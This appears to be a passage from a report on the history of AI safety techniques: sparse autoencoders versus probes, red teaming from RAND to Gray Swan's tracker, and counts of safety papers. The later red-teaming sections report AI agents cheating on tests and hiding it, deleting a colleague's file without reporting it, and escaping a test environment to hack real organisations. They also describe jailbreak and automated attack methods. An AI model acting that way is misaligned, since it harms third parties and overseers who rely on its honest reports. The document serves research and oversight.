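Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so nobody can check directly whether an autoencoder has found them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead tested whether autoencoders were useful. They reasoned that if the method was ever going to help with ambitious tasks such as detecting deception, it should already do something that simpler methods could not.

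They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, even when the user had added a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying. To make the task harder, they included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

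The researchers expected the autoencoder to do well on these new prompts. A detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data than a linear probe, which can use anything in the layer.

Instead, the probe did better on the new prompts. It scored 0.999, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. No single feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe using the autoencoder's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than one using the original activity, which suggests the autoencoder had lost some relevant information.

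The features did help the team find a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could have relied on question marks rather than harmful content. The team cleaned up the data before the main test. This probably helped the probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut, and so made the comparison somewhat unfair to the autoencoder.

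Smith and colleagues did not think one test on one model justified a change of direction by itself, but other results pointed the same way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoder features with ordinary methods on many datasets and found that the features had no consistent advantage, even with scarce or badly labelled data. Simple methods could also find flaws in datasets. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes these results as substantially more negative than the ones the researchers had posted earlier. The Smith and Kantamneni studies were not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worked on both. Apollo Research separately found that probes beat autoencoder features at detecting deception.

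Anthropic researchers, however, found that features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology, where the telling details may be scattered through a prompt. Defenders could also say that the DeepMind task favoured probes because it came with thousands of labelled examples, whereas the main attraction of an autoencoder is that it might reveal something nobody has thought to label. Smith and colleagues accepted much of this. They still expected features to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them. Other researchers took the success of simple methods as a warning that interpretability in general would outperform simpler approaches less often than they had hoped.

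The team moved on to other subjects, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models trained to deceive. János Kramár, who had worked on both Gemma Scope and the negative results, became lead author of the paper on the probes that Google uses in Gemini.

Work on sparse autoencoders continued after the cut. Google itself released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025, covering Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Anthropic kept using features in its safety assessments, and researchers elsewhere kept trying to improve the autoencoders.

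Doubts about sparse autoencoders have also grown. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders, like attribution maps before them, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a brain scanner appeared to detect social emotions in a dead salmon because the researchers had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data with known features, the kind of test that had given promising results in 2022. Three of four modern designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a network's activity fairly well while describing it with the wrong features.

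### Back to single neurons

In 2026 several groups questioned whether the autoencoders had been necessary at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported in January that neurons describe a model's computations with as few active parts as autoencoder features do. (Their lead author, Aryaman Arora, is not the Sanjeev Arora of the Princeton work.)

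In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* brought the argument to a much larger audience. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to define the problem that autoencoders were supposed to solve. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which an image network seemed to spread a car feature across neurons for dogs. "Zoom In" presented it as evidence that networks store concepts in unrelated neurons. Cammarata now says that they misread the circuit, because no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons back out.

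Cammarata also retrained the image network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were in the new version. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% have two related ones, counting positive and negative activity separately.

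On this account, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things often began by detecting one thing and later came to respond to others related to it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

These percentages depend on judgement. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Much of the change may come from newer models and better tools, or from a broader idea of what counts as one job. Cammarata says the figure varies with how much weak activity one includes and advises against relying on it too heavily.

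A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, though random text made this comparison fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

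Anthropic's contribution came from its fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would look like a meaningless mixture. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this does not show that each neuron has only one meaning.

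In a forum reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how far the Goodfire result extends. They measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% and the largest 21.5%, both far more than the 7.8% in the Qwen model. The share fell as models grew, but the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons for each word as the smallest. Explaining one prediction of a large model would therefore mean examining more neurons, even if the meaning of each were clear.

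If the argument for neurons holds up, it would change who can afford this kind of research, because neurons come with every open-weight model and a university group would not need a company to train a dictionary first. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the kind of classifier that had also beaten sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind.

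## Red teaming

Red teams usually attack a system with its owner's permission. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes this permission in its definition, according to the American news station WTOP (2026). Unlike interpretability researchers, red teamers test a model from outside, as a hostile user would, to see what they can make it do.

AI developers took the name "red teaming" from Cold War military games and the practice from military computer security. Several of their methods come from academic work on spam filters and image classifiers.

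### War games and tiger teams

At the RAND Corporation in the early 1960s, the team that played the Soviet Union in a war game was called RED. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three games about imaginary crises in Europe. The US Air Force paid for the games. In the first, five people played the Soviet Union, five played the United States and Norway, and a control team represented everyone else. Over two afternoons, each side planned in private and then explained its plans to the other, and the control team decided what happened next.

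Averch and Lavin valued such games for producing questions and hypotheses to test by other means. They did not think the games could predict a war, because the players had neither the information nor the emotional pressure of real officials. AI red teaming has a similar limit, since it can show that a model is able to do something harmful but gives little evidence of how often it will.

Computer security developed its own form of red teaming after time-sharing let many people use one computer at the same time. A user without clearance might now reach someone else's secret files. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of military computer security, reports that RAND staff tried to get past the controls of early time-sharing systems on the government's behalf. It also reports that when a defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on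 a computer it used for a secret aircraft project, the Defense Department discovered that it had no policy for this.

In June 1967 an official in the Defense Department's research and engineering office asked ARPA (now DARPA) to form a task force. Willis Ware of RAND chaired it, and its members came from intelligence agencies, companies and universities. ARPA paid for RAND to publish the result, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970). The task force warned that operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test under every condition. The report remained confidential until 1975, so most of the computer industry could not read it.

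Major Roger Schell of the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division thought Ware's group had listed problems but offered almost no solutions. In February 1972 he commissioned a second study, which the consultant James Anderson wrote up with a panel of specialists. The panel estimated that the Air Force was wasting $100 million a year because users with different clearances could not safely share one machine.

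*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) discussed "tiger teams", groups of experts who tested a system by trying to break into it. Every known team had succeeded, but the study's panel doubted the teams' value because the result depended on the members' skill, and repairing the flaws they found did not show that there were no others. If a team found nothing, the panel argued, it would still be unknown whether the system was secure.

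The panel proposed an $8 million research programme. ARPA was already paying RAND, the University of Southern California and the Livermore laboratory to examine commercial operating systems. IBM had announced it would spend $40 million on security over five years, but Anderson thought most of the money would go towards improving one of IBM's own products.

Schell also helped run the best-documented attack of the period. The Air Force Data Services Center wanted to handle Secret and Top Secret work for the Pentagon on a single Honeywell computer running the Multics operating system. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes how staff of the Electronic Systems Division tested Multics with support from the non-profit MITRE Corporation. They found weaknesses in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They concluded that Multics was not safe for users without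 clearance, but that it was much better designed than its competitors and could be used in a building where everyone had at least Secret clearance.

Karger and Schell complained that managers of other computers would rarely let anyone publish the details of a successful break-in. They thought secrecy delayed repairs without deterring capable attackers. Openness helped Multics. According to Multicians, a website about the system's history, one break-in led two researchers to propose hardware changes, which Honeywell built into its next machine.

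Anderson's panel recommended a "security kernel" as the lasting remedy. This is a part of the operating system that checks every request for data and is small enough to prove correct. AI developers have no equivalent, because nobody can identify a small part of a language model that decides whether the model will help with a crime and prove that it works. Developers therefore depend heavily on a form of testing that the panel considered weak.

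*US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar* (Hunt, 2012) calls the Defense Department the driving force behind sophisticated methods of breaking into computers. US agencies eventually used those methods in their own attacks.

### Classifiers under attack

University researchers came to the problem through spam. A spam filter is trained on old messages on the assumption that new ones will be similar, but spammers rewrite their messages to get past it. In "Adversarial Classification" (2004), Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues at the University of Washington treated this as a game between the filter and the spammer. Their filter predicted how a spammer would probably alter a message and adjusted in advance. In their tests, it did better than a filter that didn't account for the spammer's response.

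In 2013, Battista Biggio and others at the universities of Cagliari and Tübingen showed that an attacker could systematically get past several kinds of trained classifier, including ones that detect malicious PDF files. The regional government of Sardinia funded the work, and Germany's Humboldt Foundation supported one author.

A few months later, Christian Szegedy and six co-authors published a similar finding about deep neural networks, which they had come across while studying how these networks represent images. They altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, and the network then classified a school bus as an ostrich. The altered pictures often fooled other networks too, even ones trained on different data. Szegedy and two of his co-authors worked at Google, and the others were at New York University, Facebook and the University of Montreal.

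Szegedy's group named these inputs "adversarial examples" and often gets credit for discovering them. But Biggio's group had already demonstrated the weakness in simpler classifiers, and Dalvi's had described the contest between attacker and defender in 2004. The 2013 photographs attracted far more attention, perhaps because the mistakes looked absurd. By 2019 DARPA was funding a programme on defences.

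*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) applied the idea to language. The two Stanford researchers tested programs that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. Their software added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question but did not change the right answer. The average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. When the added words did not have to be grammatical, the average for four of the systems fell to 7%.

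The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that the added sentences gave people no trouble. The systems had apparently been matching words more than understanding the paragraph, and their good scores on the ordinary test had hidden this. Jia and Liang were measuring comprehension, and they hoped their results would lead to models that understood language better. A National Science Foundation fellowship supported Jia.

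### Attacking chatbots

A chatbot raises a different question, which is what it will say when someone provokes it. Facebook's AI laboratory began with the filter meant to catch offensive messages. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Emily Dinan and others asked people to write offensive messages that the filter would accept as safe, retrained it on the messages that got through, and repeated the process. The University of Maryland had already used the name "Build it, break it, fix it" for a computer security contest.

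The messages that got past the filter contained less swearing than existing collections of offensive text. They relied on figures of speech, negation, or knowledge of the world that the filter lacked. Filters trained on these messages were harder to fool, and did better still when they were also given the earlier part of the conversation. As a next step, Dinan's group suggested using the method to make chatbots themselves safe.

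The term "red teaming" was entering AI policy at about the same time. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors from universities, companies and non-profits, recommended that AI developers run red-team exercises and share what they learned. The paper is better evidence of a link between AI red teaming and computer security than the shared name is.

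Red teaming with people is slow and expensive, so Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind used a language model instead in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). The model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. The classifier was trained on conversations that Facebook had collected by asking people to provoke chatbots. In the simplest version of the test, the model wrote 500,000 questions, and about 3.7% drew an offensive reply. The chatbot also sometimes gave out real phone numbers, including those of hospitals, as its own.

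Perez and colleagues then trained the question writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its questions drew offensive replies. To keep the questions varied and readable, they penalized it for drifting from the original model, as OpenAI had done in its work on summaries. With a weak penalty, more than 40% of the questions succeeded, but most were variations on a single idea. The test had become less informative even though the success rate had risen, so a high rate alone is weak evidence that a test is thorough.

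The method also finds only the kinds of harm that its classifier can recognize. A person might notice an unfamiliar problem in a reply that the classifier would label as safe. But no company could have paid people to write half a million questions for every new version of a chatbot.

DeepMind paid for most of this work, and Perez thanks the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy for fellowships. Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the 2018 debate paper, supervised the work. Perez also co-wrote Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which Deep Ganguli led.

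Ganguli's team went back to human attackers. About 300 contractors held conversations with Anthropic's models and tried to make them say harmful things, producing 38,961 attacks. The team compared models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four kinds:

- a plain language model;
- a model with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless;
- a model whose answers had been filtered, by generating several and keeping the least harmful;
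- a model trained with RLHF.

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made no clear difference to the other three kinds. This result supported the preference training described earlier and suggested that its benefits would increase with model size. The filtered models were also hard to attack, but often because their answers were evasive.

The study's measurements had two problems. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, and about 50 of the contractors made roughly 80% of the attacks. A different 50 people might have found different faults, much as Anderson's panel had warned about tiger teams. Anthropic published the attacks so that others could study them, and described its procedures in detail, hoping to encourage common standards. It also used prompts from this work to train the first constitutional models.

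### The public event in Las Vegas

In August 2023, about 2,200 people at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, attacked language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop and did not know which company's model was answering. They earned points for getting a model to state something false, show bias or reveal information it was supposed to protect. The event produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics.

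AI Village, which runs the convention's AI programme, organized the event with two non-profits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. The White House had announced it in May, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy supported it. The companies provided the models, and the government mainly contributed its endorsement, which probably made it easier to get competitors to take part together.

A crowd is good at finding everyday faults because people from different backgrounds notice different kinds of bias or error. It is much less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Judging that takes specialist knowledge and more than 50 minutes, and the organizers could hardly have shown answers about weapons in public.

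In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-team results. It also directed NIST to write guidelines for these tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Who tests the models now

Red teaming had become routine for OpenAI by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, when the company reported that more than 50 outside experts had tested the model. Large developers now combine their own teams with automated attacks, paid specialists and prizes for outsiders. Government institutes also test models, sometimes before release.

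The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST also found cheating in 0.3% of the records it checked from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

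In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, which also funds alignment research elsewhere, tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

Testing agents has brought a danger that the tiger teams testing Multics in the 1970s did not face, because an agent can act outside the test environment. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, August 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked real people and organizations during the UK institute's tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) described the same evaluation as evidence of a growing control problem.

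Companies have had similar accidents. In July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Testers now have to protect the public from the system as well as look for its faults. This raises the cost of serious testing and may make some of it too expensive for universities.

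### Gray Swan's tracker

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the companies that make them, as InternetUA points out. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public alternative. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The results for three models released in November show how it compares them:

| Model | Safeguards failed, chemical weapons | Safeguards failed, biological weapons | Cheated on ordinary tasks |
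|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards. For the third column, Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and repeated each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked last, cheating in 62.8% of runs. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says such ordinary work is tested because cheating when little is at stake may be a warning about what a model will do when more is.

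Gray Swan also runs public contests and has paid out more than $1 million in prizes. In the latest contest, from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and got past the safeguards 157,308 times (2.8% of attempts). The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

A low rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

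P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 11.4% per attempt, an attacker needs about 25 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.3%, the attacker needs about 1,000. This large improvement gives the developer more time to notice and block the account, but 1,000 attempts is not many for a computer program.

Real attempts do not all have the same chance of success. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded even once, and those who did averaged 133 successes. Some of the others may have given up early, but the attacker's skill clearly still matters, as it did in 1972.

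The tracker gives every model the same tests, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. This also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. The UK institute and several AI companies sponsored a 2025 contest on Gray Swan's platform, and Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties make Gray Swan a less independent judge than the word "outside" suggests, especially since OpenAI's models took the top places in the cheating test. They do not show that its results are wrong, and the company publishes an independence policy.

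### Standards and security theatre

In 2024 Michael Feffer and others at Carnegie Mellon University compared recent AI red-teaming exercises to ask whether the practice was a "silver bullet or security theater". They found that the exercises differed in their purpose, who took part, what the testers could do, and what the developer did with the results. A company can say it has red-teamed a model whether it gave specialists several months or contractors an afternoon. The developer usually chooses the testers, sets the limits and decides what to publish, so it can arrange a test that it expects to pass.

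Researchers still have not settled what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (November 2026), a paper on evaluating harmfulness in red teaming, takes up this question, which divided Anthropic's reviewers four years earlier. An answer may break a model's rules and still be too vague or inaccurate to help anyone do harm. If one laboratory counts such answers as successes and another does not, their success rates cannot be compared.

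Defenders of current practice can point to common tests such as HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests that academic and non-profit researchers published in 2024, and to Gray Swan's tracker. They can also argue that with too much standardization, developers would prepare for the known tests while real attackers tried something else. This is a fair argument against standardizing the attacks, but a weaker excuse for failing to report how many people took part, how long they had, what access they were given and which faults remain.

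The best answer to the charge that red teaming is just for show is that red teams find faults which developers then fix, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. A failed attack is harder to interpret. In a test Anthropic described in early 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its safety classifiers, and none found a single method that got past them on all ten forbidden questions. When the company opened a later version to the public that February, 339 people took part, and within a week one of them found a method that worked at every level of the challenge.

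## How the cases compare, and what counts of papers show

The table sets nine of the techniques against the four steps. Each cell names who did the work, then who paid.

| Technique | Core idea | First demonstration | Scale-up to language models | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Universities and public institutes, 1927–2012; mostly mission agencies | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017; donors and Google | OpenAI, 2019–2022; company | OpenAI, 2022; company |
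| DPO | Stanford, 2023; university seed grant and US Office of Naval Research | Stanford, 2023; same funders | Meta and Alibaba, 2024; companies | Meta and Alibaba, 2024; companies |
| Constitutional AI | Partly Ai2 and a California university, 2021; non-profit and a Microsoft fellowship | Anthropic, 2022; company | Anthropic, 2022; company | Anthropic, by 2023; company |
| Assistance games | Berkeley, 2016; DARPA, National Science Foundation and non-profits | Berkeley, 2016–2025; science agency, defence fellowship and Open Philanthropy | Not reached | Not reached |
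| Debate | OpenAI, 2018; presumably donors | OpenAI, 2018; presumably donors | Universities, non-profits and Google DeepMind, 2023–2024; science agency, philanthropic funders and companies | Not reached |
| Linear probes | Montreal, 2016; Canadian and Quebec science agencies | Montreal, 2016; same funders | Google DeepMind and others, by 2025; company | Google, by 2026; company |
| Activation patching | Epidemiologists and a computer scientist, 1992–2001; funder not established | Harvard, Palo Alto Research Center and others, 2020; private fellowship and university money | MIT, Northeastern and the Technion, 2022; Open Philanthropy, DARPA and Israeli funders | Not reached |
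| Sparse autoencoders | Cornell, 1996; US National Institute of Mental Health | Facebook, Berkeley and New York University, 2021; no grant named | EleutherAI and Anthropic, 2023; philanthropic funders and company | Anthropic's safety assessments; company |
| Red teaming | RAND and the US military, 1960s–1970s; Air Force and ARPA | Facebook, 2019; company | DeepMind and Anthropic, 2022; companies | OpenAI, by 2023; company |

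Seven of the nine core ideas came from outside the AI companies, and public money paid for at least part of six. The sponsors usually wanted something other than alignment, such as robot swarms, a theory of vision or a secure computer for the Air Force. Of those six, only assistance games started with a backer interested in alignment.

Companies did most of the scaling up, with activation patching the clearest exception. Companies also release most of the models, so they were bound to fill the last column, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks.

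Debate doesn't fit the pattern at all, because a company had the idea and universities and non-profits then did much of the testing on language models. Constitutional AI is a partial exception, since others had tried written principles before Anthropic used a model as the judge. Web forums also contributed to interpretability. A hobbyist posted the logit lens on LessWrong, and a start-up's report on the Alignment Forum prompted one of the two main 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders.

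Universities sometimes improved a technique after companies had taken it up. Stanford's DPO simplified RLHF, and a researcher at Berkeley helped show that some popular attribution maps barely depended on the network they were supposed to explain. Companies also found problems in their own work. OpenAI staff found the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate, and Google DeepMind published the results that led it to cut back on sparse autoencoders.

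Nine well-known techniques are a biased sample, like the weapons in Project Hindsight and the innovations in TRACES. Counts of papers start from everything published in a given set of venues, so they offer a partial check on that bias.

### Who writes the papers and who pays

In July 2026 a small team released a classification of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The team used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract, and it labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, not yet including NeurIPS). Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457.

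Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, these three frontier companies account for at most about a tenth of the total, since some papers may be counted twice. Counts of conference papers understate company research, however, because a good deal of it appears only as preprints or on company websites.

The team also searched the papers for a hand-picked list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. It found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. All three are philanthropic funders. The published results give no figure for the National Science Foundation, DARPA or any other government agency, which the list apparently leaves out. The counts therefore show that Open Philanthropy dominates safety philanthropy, but not that it paid for more of this research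 than governments did.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), a wider study, suggests how much public funding the count of safety papers may miss. It used the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Public or non-profit bodies had funded 51% of them and large technology companies 10%, while the rest named no funder. If safety papers are at all similar, governments supported hundreds of the 2,328.

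*A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post from July 2026, does count government money in tracing the field's history. It records 323 events since 2005, including about $764 million in individual grants, and concludes that governments overtook philanthropy around 2023. But it counts only money labelled as safety funding. DARPA appears with $10 million for a programme on adversarial attacks, but its Explainable AI programme isn't listed among the government funders, and interpretability gets about $1 million in all. In the nine cases, public money was there from the beginning under other names, so the public money that arrived around 2023 was new only in being labelled as safety funding. The post also warns that the number of events depends on how hard one looks, and that recent years were easier to document.

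### Who gets cited

Companies look far more important in citation counts. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four gives OpenAI half the credit.

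| Papers on generative AI | Papers, after dividing credit | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |

In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The companies' lead came from alignment and testing, while the universities led on ethics and bias. Counting safety papers instead of citations mostly removes the companies' lead, although Google DeepMind still published more than any of the universities.

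These citation totals depend heavily on a few papers. The data omit the InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research was 17,709, and including that paper would have raised it by almost three quarters.

The starting date matters even more for tracing origins. Seven of the nine core ideas in the table predate 2020, so the comparison starts after most of them were invented. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that citations do not measure originality and that universities often establish the concepts that companies then apply and refine. Their figures are good evidence of who scaled the ideas up, and match the table on that point.

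Gnewuch and Ruas found a similar advantage for company-funded papers in AI research generally. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those with no named funder. They also calculated a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and took this to mean that funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations. That share is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is under 2%.

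They also reported that company-funded papers increasingly cite one another. The effect is small. The share of citations going from company-funded papers to other company-funded papers was about two percentage points above the average, and the other two groups cited papers from their own group even more disproportionately. The categories are also imprecise. Many papers by company staff probably count as unfunded, and "company-funded" may largely mean university research with a company sponsor.

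The average reference in these papers was about five years old, and the three funding groups differed by only a few months. A count of direct citations will therefore favor whoever worked on a technique most recently and give almost no credit to a statistician who published in 1952.

### Who works with whom

Co-authorship shows how people carry ideas between institutions, which neither kind of count does. *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, maps co-authorship across 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and more than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network.

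Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers of any institutions in the sample, but elite universities were much more central to the network because the companies' staff wrote mainly with one another. The links between groups depended on a few people. Fewer than 10% of authors had listed more than one affiliation, yet they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who did most to connect others. Most had changed sectors mid-career. This matches the cases, where researchers such as John Schulman and Geoffrey Irving took their work with them when they changed employers.

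Readers raised two good objections. First, the students chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists and forum favourites, so the network reflects what one community regards as its classics. Second, training programmes such as MATS use mentors from companies, but the trainees may list the university where they are studying, so some of the apparent importance of universities could come from that. The students accepted that they needed to check this and planned to compare their results with a larger sample.

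### What counts as safety

Every figure so far depends on what the researchers counted as safety. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Toner and Acharya grouped papers by their citations to one another and looked for groups working on robustness, interpretability or reward learning. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, trained a model to identify papers related to safety, using what its *Still a drop in the bucket* calls a "very broad definition". In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to find papers on safety or ethics at twelve conferences.

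| Count | What it covers | Safety papers | Share of the papers searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Three technical areas, all AI research | About 15,200 | Under 1% |
| ETO | Very broad, all AI research, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety without ethics, twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| July 2026 classification | Safety of advanced AI, three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
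| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability, generative AI at eleven institutions, 2020–2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |

Adding ethics papers and papers that mix safety and ethics raises Roytburg and Miller's share from 2.8% to 6.3%. The July 2026 team excluded fairness, truthfulness and general explainability from its safety category, so a wider definition would have raised its share too.

Which organizations appear to lead the field also depends on the definition. According to ETO's *AI safety*, eight of the ten organizations with the most articles between 2019 and 2024 were universities or public research academies, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646. The German engineering company Bosch was among the ten companies with the most articles, with 93. OpenAI and Anthropic were not, though they are near the top of Strauss and colleagues' citation count. A broad definition includes work on the reliability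 of industrial systems, and a database of scholarly literature can miss research that companies publish themselves. OpenAlex, the source of much of Strauss and colleagues' data, contained no Anthropic papers, so the researchers collected them from the company's website.

Even a single organization's count can change. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported that 40% of about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, or roughly 12,000, had at least one American author. ETO's figure for 2019 to 2024 is 21%, or 11,829 articles. American output grew by 66% over those later years, so the number ought to have risen. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improvements to its data on where authors work, which may explain much of the fall.

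The hardest question in deciding which papers to count is whether the researchers' motive should matter. Toner and Acharya thought reward learning an awkward fit for AI safety because much of the research aimed to make robots respond better to individual users. Two of the three most-cited reward learning papers were the early Berkeley and Stanford work on inverse reinforcement learning, and the third was a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations. In a discussion of the *TAI safety bibliographic database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of "transformative AI", one of its makers leaned towards excluding some papers that would have existed even if nobody had been worried about such systems. That is reasonable if the aim is to follow a research community, but doing the same for the nine techniques would remove most of the early publicly funded work and make it look as if safety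 researchers had invented nearly everything.

### The dispute over academia

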